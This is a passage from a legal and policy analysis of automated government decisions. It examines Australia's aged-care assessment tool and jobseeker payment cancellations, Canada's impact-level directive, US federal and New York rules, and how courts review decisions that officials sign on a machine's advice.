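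Her immediate example was an aged-care assessment tool, covered in the next chapter, whose results officials could not override for most of a year. She argued that the government's remedy for that tool would not prevent the same problem in the NDIS or the social security system. In her survey, which covered only one electorate, more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them.

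Organisations for older and disabled people want much the same thing. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing said people need access to "a real person with authority to review and change" an automated decision. That requirement alone would give the reviewer power over the outcome, but the reviewer might still act only after the decision and only on request. Chaney's requirement of oversight and override could bring someone in earlier for high-risk decisions, if agencies employ enough officials.

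Chaney's bill has not become law. It cannot pass the House of Representatives without the support of the government, which has a majority there and has said only that it is developing a framework. Until that framework exists, each new statute can set its own rules for how much a computer program may decide.

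## Officials who could not change the computer's result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much care the government funds for each person in Australia's home care programme for older people. An assessor may spend up to three hours on a complex case, and a second official has to approve the result, but the law forbids either of them to change it. In Australia's system of penalties for jobseekers, by contrast, Parliament gave officials the power to decide whether to cancel someone's payments, but the software went on cancelling them automatically.

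### Three hours with an assessor

The home care programme, Support at Home, uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A trained assessor visits or telephones an older person, asks about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification, and another assigns a priority category. Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24 per cent of assessments take place by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

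The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which suggests how the person might use the funding, but the algorithm does not process them. If Ruth applied under this programme, the assessor could note that her daughter had moved abroad, but this would not affect Ruth's funding unless one of the fixed questions covered the same point. Telephoning Ruth would not solve the problem, because the official could know everything relevant and still be unable to act on it.

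The file then goes to an assessment delegate, who exercises the powers of the System Governor, a statutory office held by the head of the health department. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 10* (2026), clinical delegates can approve people at every classification level, while non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level support, equipment and home modifications. But delegates can't choose a different level, even if they think the level is wrong.

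Senator David Pocock asked the department what delegates were for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official there, answered that they check whether assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor," she said. In her account, the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

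This arrangement does well on three of the four questions. A person must act, must do so before the decision takes effect, and often has far more time and information than an official with 36 seconds for each file. It fails only on power, because the officials cannot change the result and can do little except make sure that the answers are right.

### Why the government removed the override

In a small trial in 2022, assessors who used the tool to interview actors playing older people could override its result. Early departmental guidance also promised an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who helped design the original framework and now receives home care, called the outcome a betrayal of the framework's original intent, according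 to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

The government's main defence is consistency. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got very different care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of the home care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

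The regional figures are good evidence of a problem, since need alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because a shortage of carers would also leave funds unused. But an algorithm guarantees only that the same answers produce the same classification. Two assessors may still answer differently about the same person, especially if one visits and the other telephones. Some of the old inconsistency may therefore have moved into the answers, where it is harder to detect.

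The department's second defence is that the tool depends on assessors using their clinical judgement to fill it in. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The tool's handling of motor neurone disease supports her point. It repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent these cases were, although the disease can worsen very quickly. On 3 June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with the disease. An assessor who could override the tool could have dealt with the first such case the same day, and could do the same for the next disease that the algorithm handles badly.

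### What the reviews and the Ombudsman found

Brennan and colleagues note that the department had received 834 requests for review by March 2026. Liao reports that the total had reached 989 by early June, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989. Reviewers changed 132 results and confirmed 92. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

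Of the reviews that either confirmed or changed a result, 59 per cent changed it. As with appeals in the disability scheme, this isn't the tool's error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, fewer than 1 per cent of the people assessed asked for a review. But a review can take up to 90 days, and HelloCare reports that some families are reluctant to ask for one because they fear a lower classification. Some successful reviews may also have corrected an assessor's answers without finding fault with the algorithm.

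The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the assessments in April. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the report, which came out on 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and confirmed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the results. Without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

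The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and said the assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial of the questions also provides little evidence about what happens once nobody can correct the answer. The Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically right, so nobody outside the department has established how often the tool is wrong. The department may not know how often its own officials think the tool is wrong, because its representatives could not say at the Senate hearing how many times delegates had challenged a result.

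### Who may override, and on what test

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. The bill would let a qualified assessor vary the result if she judged it clinically wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. Like Kate Chaney's bill, it can't pass the House of Representatives without the government's support. A government speaker quoted by Aged Care Insite objected that "unfettered discretion" for assessors would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care.

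Under pressure from the bill, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a narrower solution. Delegates will be able to refer a case to the System Governor, who may then change the result, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). The government expects this route to open in January 2027. As of early December 2026, assessors and delegates can correct the answers they enter into the tool but still have no power to replace its result.

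The government says the qualifying cases will involve "extenuating" or exceptional circumstances. According to The Medical Republic, Chaney says the concession covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The Ombudsman recommended a broader test, under which delegates themselves could substitute a decision if the outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

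The choice of test would matter a great deal to Ruth. Nine hours of help is not clearly incorrect for a woman of 81, and a daughter moving away is hardly exceptional. An assessor who had visited Ruth at home might still be confident that she needed eleven. Under the Ombudsman's test, a delegate who agreed could award the extra hours, but under the government's test, the delegate might never pass the case on.

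Another problem with the government's route is that the assessor, who has met Ruth, can't change her classification, while the System Governor, who can change it, knows only what is in the file. The route could work for a few dramatic cases a month, but if thousands of people qualified, the System Governor would face much the same bottleneck as the chief executive of the disability scheme, unless the new law lets other officials decide. The route is roundabout however many people qualify, because the delegate who sends the case up is already exercising the System Governor's powers.

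Instead of banning overrides, the government could address its concern about consistency by letting delegates override a result if they gave written reasons, and publishing how often they did so in each region. A region that raised 60 per cent of its classifications would stand out. This would take more staff time than a ban and would probably raise spending on care, which may be part of the government's objection. The department has said that aged-care funding is limited.

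### The jobseekers' payments

The jobseeker case involves far fewer people, but the legal failure is clearer. To receive income support, many unemployed Australians must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the government has enforced these through the Targeted Compliance Framework, most of which runs on automated software. Someone who misses an obligation without a valid reason may receive a demerit. After five demerits, and reviews of whether they are capable of meeting the requirements, the person can enter the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

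Even at the lowest jobseeker rate quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), people who were already living below the poverty line lose about 1,430 dollars over those four weeks.

Until April 2022, the law required officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they were satisfied that the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced this duty with a discretion, so officials who had reached those conclusions also had to consider the person's circumstances and decide whether to impose the penalty at all.

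For example, a man who sleeps in his car might forget an appointment. Forgetting may not be a reasonable excuse, so under the old law he would lose his payment. Under the new law, an official could accept that he had no reasonable excuse and still decide that four weeks without money would do more harm than good.

The software was never updated to reflect the amendment. It went on cancelling payments as if the old duty still applied, and 964 people lost their income support without anyone considering their circumstances. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. Another 45 people then had their payments cancelled automatically under a related section, bringing the total to 1,009. The department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September.

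The department had developed the amendment itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department's policy staff had not consulted enough with its operational staff or with Services Australia while drafting it. Neither agency's quality checks identified the error. A check that compared the software with its original specification would have found nothing wrong, because the software was still doing what its designers intended in 2018. Once the department discovered the error, it took too long to stop the cancellations.

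The 2022 legislation also required the department to make a "Digital Protections Framework", a set of safeguards for automation, but by August 2025 it had not done so. Jobseekers received neither these safeguards nor the human judgement that Parliament had provided for.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the software cancelled about 36 people's payments a month under the amended section. Unlike in the disability scheme, the caseload was small enough that a handful of trained officials could have read every file and telephoned every person.

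### What happened to the cancellations

The Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that both agencies had acted contrary to law. He recommended that cancellations under the amended section not resume until the department was satisfied that its systems complied with the law. He also recommended adding the missing safeguards, training staff annually on how to exercise a discretion, and making a plan to correct errors. The plan could include remedies for whole groups, so that people would not have to prove their cases individually. The department accepted all the recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), and Services Australia accepted many of them.

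A second report, in December 2025, examined whether the decisions were fair and reasonable and whether the agencies had adequate plans to compensate the people affected. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. A separate assurance review compared the framework with systems in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that none of them relied on high levels of automation, and that those that automated anything mostly used it for analysis, not enforcement. The Australian government's 2026 budget listed the framework as an "unquantifiable liability", which suggests that the government does not yet know what the errors will cost.

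The pause does not cover every penalty. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, complains that the government has let temporary payment suspensions continue without producing evidence that they are lawful. A suspension is less drastic than a cancellation, but it may still cause someone with no savings to miss a rent payment.

### Two different failures

In aged care, the government deliberately removed officials' power to change the computer's result, and the law supports that removal. Only a change in the law can give a delegate the right to award a different classification; more staff, better training or another hour with the applicant would not. In the jobseeker scheme, officials had the power from April 2022, but the process had no step at which anyone used it.

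The difference affects what people can do about a bad result. A jobseeker can argue that the cancellation was unlawful because the law required an official to exercise discretion and no official did. An older person with a low classification can't make that argument, since the law gives the delegate no discretion. This may be why the Ombudsman called the jobseeker programme contrary to law and the aged-care programme merely unreasonable, although the aged-care tool affects many more people.

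Whether officials see the computer's result also affects how soon anyone notices an error. Assessors could not override the aged-care tool, but they complained within weeks because they could see a result they thought was wrong. In the jobseeker scheme, no official got as far as disagreeing with a cancellation, so the error lasted more than two years.

### Does entering the data count?

The health department's defence implies that an assessment is less automated because a person supplies the answers. This argument has some merit, since whether Ruth can wash herself safely is a clinical judgement. A good assessor may notice that she holds on to the sink while saying that she can. A program that took its facts from a register would miss that, and a different answer could change her classification.

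A person recorded the data behind most automated decisions, so if entering data were enough to make a decision human, hardly any of them would count as automated. In *Pintarich*, the tax officer typed the figures into the template, and the court still held that he had not decided to remit the interest. European regulators ask whether a person has the authority to change the decision, and an aged-care delegate does not have that authority.

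A more useful test is whether anyone could award something different once the answers are fixed. In the aged-care system, nobody in the assessment process can, so the step from Ruth's needs to her funding is fully automated, however much human skill went into describing those needs. The jobseeker scheme fails the same test. Officials were supposed to investigate whether people in the penalty zone had a reasonable excuse, which is a real judgement about an individual. But once they had answered that question, the software set the penalty from their answer, as if no further decision were needed.

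Officials who control only the answers may also be tempted to change them to get a different result. An assessor who is convinced that Ruth needs more help could record her as slightly less steady on the stairs than she is. This would be hard to do precisely while the algorithm was secret, but it becomes easier as the department publishes how it works. Ruth might get the care she needs, but the department's records would not show that the assessor disagreed with the algorithm's result.

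## Human decision or later human review in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government bases the human's role in an automated decision on an estimate of how much harm the system could do. The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which serves the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. A department must complete a questionnaire before it puts a system into use, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

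The directive dates from 2019, and the government last amended it in June 2025. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the changes, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

### The four levels

The score bands below come from the current questionnaire, and the other columns come from the directive's 2023 text. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule for the two upper levels the same way.

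| Level | Share of the maximum score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | A program |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | A program |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Only a human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Only a human |

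Other duties increase with the level. From level II up, an outside expert must review the system, and anyone refused a benefit must receive an individual explanation. A level III system needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

The third column suggests why only the upper levels require a human to decide. If a department can quickly undo a mistake, it can let a program decide and correct errors when people complain. If it can't, a correction may come too late. But a decision can be reversible even when its effects are not. The care agency could raise Ruth's award from nine hours to eleven after six months, but that wouldn't give her the meals and baths she had missed.

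The 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points" at the upper levels but does not explain what the human should do. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the latest amendments, was more specific. Humans would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and could override it. Departments would have to record overrides and use them to find faults. At levels I and II, humans would also be able to override decisions but would not have to review each one. The draft did not mention how much time a reviewer should have.

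### Scoring a system

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about the system's impact, for example on people's rights, health and income, account for 52 points, and questions about data account for 55. A system with the greatest possible impact and no other risk would therefore score 31 per cent and be placed at level II, where a human doesn't have to make the decision. Real systems also score points on other questions, but a system with the maximum impact score would need about 34 of those points to reach level III.

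Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to manage the risks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of these mitigation points, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. For example, a system with 98 risk points, or 58 per cent, would drop from level III to level II, with about 83 points, or 49 per cent. The department would then have removed the need for a human decision by consulting widely and keeping good records. These precautions are worthwhile, but an audit trail doesn't make it easier for someone to recover from a wrong refusal.

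Departments answer the questions themselves. Under the guidance, they should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer.

PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how this works in practice. PSPC, the federal procurement department, also runs the government's payroll, where a pay system called Phoenix had caused a large backlog of errors and delays. The department designed an AI assistant to gather the facts of a case, compare them with official procedures and recommend a solution to a pay officer. The prototype used synthetic data on employees who had temporarily filled a higher post and whose cases were more than a year old.

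The assistant received four points because it would make assessments that require judgement, two because it would support an officer instead of deciding alone, and three because the affected employees were particularly vulnerable. Using personal information and connecting to other IT systems added four points each. PSPC rated the assistant's effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point.

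The assistant's risk score was 54, and PSPC earned 37 mitigation points. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. Using those maximums, PSPC earned just over 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which qualified it for a 15 per cent deduction from the risk score. With one point fewer, it would not have qualified. The deduction lowered the risk score to 46, or 37 per cent of the maximum, which put the assistant on level II, the same level it would have been on without the deduction.

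PSPC planned to leave every decision to its pay officers, although level II did not require this. In the assessment, its answer about health and well-being said that these officers would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction, but did not discuss employees waiting for their pay. PSPC justified the low economic score partly by the savings the tool might bring. It might have answered differently if it had considered an employee owed eleven months of higher salary.

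Scores from different assessments are not always comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Employment Insurance tool placed it on level I with 30 points, while the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a backlog tool in the same programme show level II with 27. Changes to the questionnaire probably explain why the tool with more points was on the lower level.

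### Scope and enforcement

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final say, and in this respect it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It includes tools that only summarise a file for the officer, as well as simple fixed-rule programs if the rules replace someone's judgement.

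The directive has large gaps, however. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses most people's taxes and is exempt under its own statute. It also excludes national security systems, research and testing, and systems that predate April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified them. It doesn't apply to programs that only calculate an amount or apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. Departments can ask a government review board for exceptions to particular requirements. The directive doesn't bind provinces and municipalities, which provide many of the services people depend on.

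The 2023 text lets the Treasury Board respond to breaches with any measure that Canada's law on government finance allows. The consultation draft proposed deleting this clause. When Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) was asked in 2023 whether anyone had broken the directive, it replied that nobody in the department had been found to have done so, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). The department had also received a perfect score on compliance in a government management review. It had published seven assessments, more than any other department, and all seven systems were at level II. The directive therefore did not require a human to make the final decision in any of them, including one that processed applications from the spouses of people living in Canada.

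The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, and an applicant can't sue merely because a department scored a system wrongly. She can ask a court to review the decision she received, and a breach of the directive may help her argue that the process was unfair. A statute could give her more rights, but Canada's proposed AI law lapsed before the 2025 election, and a privacy bill tabled in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, though it imposes some duties on automated decisions, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026).

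### Automatic approvals and human refusals

IRCC gives its officers a larger role than the directive requires. Its system for visitor visas sorts applications from abroad and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. An officer then checks whether anything else bars them from Canada and makes the final decision. When IRCC (2022) extended the system to all such applications, it announced that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programs that give final approval to some applicants without an officer. One handles electronic travel authorisations, and the other handled emergency travel from Ukraine.

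This is a sensible division of work. Few applicants want an official to reconsider an approval, and people fleeing a war have good reason to prefer a quick one. Officers then spend their time on applications that might be refused.

But a refusal made by a person can still give the applicant little explanation. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official assessment of the visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. One traveller, who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stop in Canada, had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars. The refusal letter called the traveller's finances insufficient without explaining how much would have been enough. Other applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their refusals. These posts aren't a representative sample, and they don't show what part, if any, the software played in a particular case.

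According to Das and colleagues, officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis of an application. This usefully stops them from simply copying its conclusion, but an officer who doesn't know why the system put a file in the slow queue can't tell whether it belongs in the fast one. IRCC rated the system's impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only sorts and approves applications. But for a pregnant woman whose parents want to visit before the birth, a place in the wrong queue could matter as much as a refusal.

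### The American memorandum

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, has one threshold instead of Canada's four levels. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses meet this test, including decisions on important federal benefits and services, but an agency's chief AI officer can determine in writing that a particular use does not.

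Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight suited to how the AI is used and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies can meet this last requirement through an existing appeal process.

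The memorandum does not generally require a human to make the initial decision. If Ruth applied to an American federal agency, software could award her nine hours, and she could then ask for a person to review the decision. The memorandum requires this review only "where appropriate", so the agency has some room to argue that it is unnecessary. It also does not specify how long the reviewer should spend on her case.

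The previous memorandum, from March 2024, required agencies to notify people whom the AI had negatively affected and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 dropped both requirements. The loss of the notice requirement may be more serious, because a person who doesn't know that AI was involved has less reason to ask for a human.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which help outsiders find out where the systems are, but not how many people asked for a human review or how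 many obtained a different result.

As in Canada, the central government enforces these rules against its own agencies. The memorandum gives Ruth nothing she can sue on.

### New York's shorter law

New York came close to a much stronger rule. The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally required "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems for public assistance or other decisions that materially affected people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system and its limitations, and have authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. Few laws describe the human's role so well, although this one did not mention time either.

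The governor had signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which the legislature did in February 2025. The amended law focuses on disclosing the automated tools that agencies use in employment decisions and on keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems. A New Yorker whose benefits depend on an algorithm therefore cannot use this law to demand a human reviewer, and has to rely on the ordinary hearing rules for the benefit and on the constitution.

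### Who waits while the decision is wrong

The US constitution forbids the government to take away someone's property without due process of law, and individuals can enforce this in court. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to the timing of human hearings in two cases, neither involving computers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing, and trying to get food and pay rent would leave her little energy to fight the decision.

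In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. It weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error and the value of a further safeguard, and the cost to the government. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the Court thought medical records were easier to assess on paper than the disputes over conduct common in welfare cases. It acknowledged that a final decision could take more than a year.

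Like Canada's levels, these cases take the stakes into account, but they focus more on what happens during the wait. As a new applicant, Ruth would have a weaker claim to a hearing before the decision than if the agency were cutting hours she already had.

The two approaches differ partly in who bears the effects of an error until someone corrects it. If an official has to decide first, everybody may wait longer, including the many people whose cases are simple. With review on request, most people get a quick answer, but those wrongly refused have to challenge the decision and go without the money or care while they wait. Some American benefit programmes reduce this burden by continuing existing payments if the recipient asks for a hearing in time, which also gives the agency a reason to hear the case quickly.

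### How few people appeal

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people appealed 11.7 per cent of the insurers' refusals to authorise treatment in 2023. Of those appeals, 81.7 per cent succeeded at least in part, so the insurers reversed nearly one refusal in ten. Nobody tested the other 88 per cent on appeal. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved. A far smaller share of people seek review in Australian aged care, but that share is calculated from everyone assessed, including people who were satisfied.

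None of these figures is an error rate, partly because people with time, a helpful relative or a good doctor may be more likely to appeal. In *Eldridge*, the Supreme Court noted that the reversal rate for disability decisions was 58.6 per cent if one counted only contested decisions and 3.3 per cent if one counted all of them. An agency that uses the second figure to defend its software is assuming that every uncontested decision was correct.

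Suppose a computer program decides 10,000 applications and wrongly gives 500 people too little. An official who spent ten minutes on each file beforehand would need almost 1,700 hours and would probably still miss some of the errors. If only a tenth of the 500 asked for a review, and each review took two hours, the reviews would take 100 hours. Review on request takes little time largely because so few people request it, and even if all 50 reviews succeeded, 450 people would still have too little.

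### Deciding the case again

A reviewer who decides afresh needs the applicant's original documents as well as the system's result. She needs to know which facts the system used so that she can look for any it missed. She also needs the power to accept new evidence and substitute her own figure, and enough time to reach one. If she sees Ruth's nine hours first, she may only ask whether nine is defensible rather than how much help Ruth needs.

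The Canadian consultation draft would help with some of this. After a refusal at level II or above, the department would have to tell the applicant the main factors behind the system's output and how officers had used it. It would also have to ensure that ways to challenge the decision were timely, effective and easy to use. These duties help only if the department has staff to review decisions. Canada plans to cut about 40,000 federal public service positions, according to The Button Newsletter, and reviewers' jobs are easy to cut when few people appeal.

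The best argument for later review is that it can free officials to work on disputed cases, provided the agency keeps those officials. In the example of 10,000 applications, the program might approve 8,000 in full. Officials who had ten minutes for each file would then have 50 minutes for each of the remaining 2,000, and could telephone most of those applicants before deciding, without any of them having to complain first.

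This works for a visa, which an applicant either gets or doesn't. Ruth's award of nine hours of help is harder to classify. The agency could count it as an approval and issue it automatically, although she needs eleven. To prevent that, the agency would have to treat any award below what the applicant asked for as a possible refusal, and it would have to ask applicants on the form how much help they think they need.

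## How courts review decisions an official signed on a machine's advice

Under most systems, an official's name still appears on the decision. Suppose the care agency's system proposes nine hours of care for Ruth, and an official called Martin signs the award. If his involvement counts as meaningful, Article 22 probably does not protect her unless the score itself was the decision. She can still ask for judicial review. If the judges find that Martin used his power unlawfully, they will usually quash the award and send the case back to the agency.

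Judges developed the relevant rules for officials who relied too heavily on colleagues, policies or advisers, and have rarely had to apply them to AI. Tomlinson and Thomas, in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, warn that with so few British judgments to guide them, public bodies may adopt systems that later turn out to be unlawful. By then, they may depend heavily on those systems.

### Who really decided

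The head of the agency can delegate the power over Ruth's hours to Martin, but neither can delegate it to software. *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the New South Wales Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about state agencies, explains that only a legal person can hold a statutory power. A legal person is a human being or a body such as a statutory corporation.

The report suggests that the *Carltona* principle, which lets officials act for a minister, might extend to some help from machines. But whoever holds the power must keep control of the decision, and the help must be a practical necessity, not just a way to save money.

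Martin may therefore consult the system but must not let it decide. To win on this ground, Ruth would have to prove that he did let it decide, but his signature suggests that he made the decision himself. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) proposes using *Carltona* against machine-learning systems, whose route to a particular result may be impossible to trace. Ruth would then need to show only that Martin had no real part in settling on nine hours, not how the system arrived at that figure.

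Courts may not be very receptive to the argument that an official who relied on a machine's advice unlawfully delegated the decision. According to Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, the English rule against delegation was meant to keep decisions with the right person but now readily permits a great deal of delegation within government. Judges used to junior staff deciding in a minister's name may see little difference when a program does most of an official's work.

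### When a recommendation becomes a rule

An official with a discretion must not fetter it by treating a policy as a fixed rule and refusing to consider exceptions. Lord Reid made this point when he said that officials must listen to anyone with something new to say. A related rule forbids an official to let someone else dictate how the discretion is exercised. In 2021 the NSW Ombudsman knew of no court that had applied this rule to a machine, but thought its principle could cover an official who adopts a computer's output without reflection.

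The report compares some software to a policy manual, which is lawful if it leaves the official free to depart from it. A screen that proposes nine hours and accepts any other number would seem to pass that test. The report focuses on what happens over time. Few people will blame Martin for accepting a proposal that turns out to be wrong, but they probably will blame him if he overrules the system and is wrong.

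The Ombudsman's main argument is that a legislature that grants a discretion has chosen not to settle the outcome by fixed rules, and an agency must respect that choice. On this view, if officials can no longer exercise genuine discretion once a system is in place, or in practice do not, the system is inconsistent with the statute and its outputs are unlawful. This is a demanding standard because it covers even a system that officials can override but never do.

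The argument grew out of a dispute over software that Revenue NSW, the state's revenue agency, used to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. Many of those people were already short of money. After complaints, the agency changed the system to take more account of hardship. The Ombudsman still doubted that the changed system was consistent with the statute, which gave officials discretion, and a senior barrister confirmed those doubts in a legal opinion. The barrister drew on the "mental process" test from *Pintarich*, which had helped the tax office in that case but counted against Revenue NSW here. The opinion is not a judgment, so a court might disagree.

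The argument rests on the statute, so the legislature can defeat it by changing the statute. Brennan and colleagues quoted the argument to oppose the Australian disability bill, but Parliament passed the bill.

Even where Martin still has discretion, Ruth would need evidence of how he treats recommendations in general. A record of accepting them all would not by itself prove that he was following a rule of his own.

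Timing can be better evidence. The Ombudsman describes Australian immigration cases in which the Federal Court compared when decision-makers received the papers with when they decided. The court overturned some decisions because the decision-makers could not have read the material in that time. Ruth could make much the same argument if the agency's log showed that Martin had her file, including a four-page medical report, for 36 seconds. The agency would reply that a decision about home care needs less thought than one about deportation, and the Ombudsman accepts that the consideration required varies with the consequences.

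### What the official had to find out

In English law, the duty to make reasonable inquiries comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep them, which left it little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan. In 1976 the House of Lords held that his order was unlawful.

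Samiul Huq writes that Lord Diplock asked two questions, whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had to consider whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all, not just whether the selection of pupils would be satisfactory. He hadn't established whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

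Both questions apply well to a decision made on a machine's advice. The statute requires Martin to ask how many hours are appropriate to Ruth's needs. If he asks only whether nine hours is plausible for a woman of 81, he has asked the wrong question. Asking the right one may make him realise that he lacks information he needs, such as who cooks for her.

But a claimant cannot win merely by identifying something the official should have checked. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), people who claimed a family connection with the medieval king Richard III complained that the justice secretary had not consulted widely enough about his reburial. The High Court rejected their claim, holding that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to investigate and how far. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, and the missing information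 must be so important that the decision is irrational without it.

Calling Ruth would have been sensible, but that alone does not make the failure to call unlawful. Her case would be stronger if she had written on the form that her circumstances had changed and asked someone to ring her. The agency's broad discretion under the statute would also help her, because the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider the discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

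### Does the duty cover the software?

In December 2026 Samiul Huq argued that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the person affected. How much it has to find out about the system would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading administrative law textbook, wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the ordinary English standard, under which judges ask whether any reasonable authority could have acted as this one did, is strict enough. He suggests that judges could look more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq would keep the ordinary standard. He thinks an authority that relies substantially on a system's recommendation may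 need to know how reliable the system is before it can rationally use the recommendation, so judges can require more inquiries without adopting a new test.

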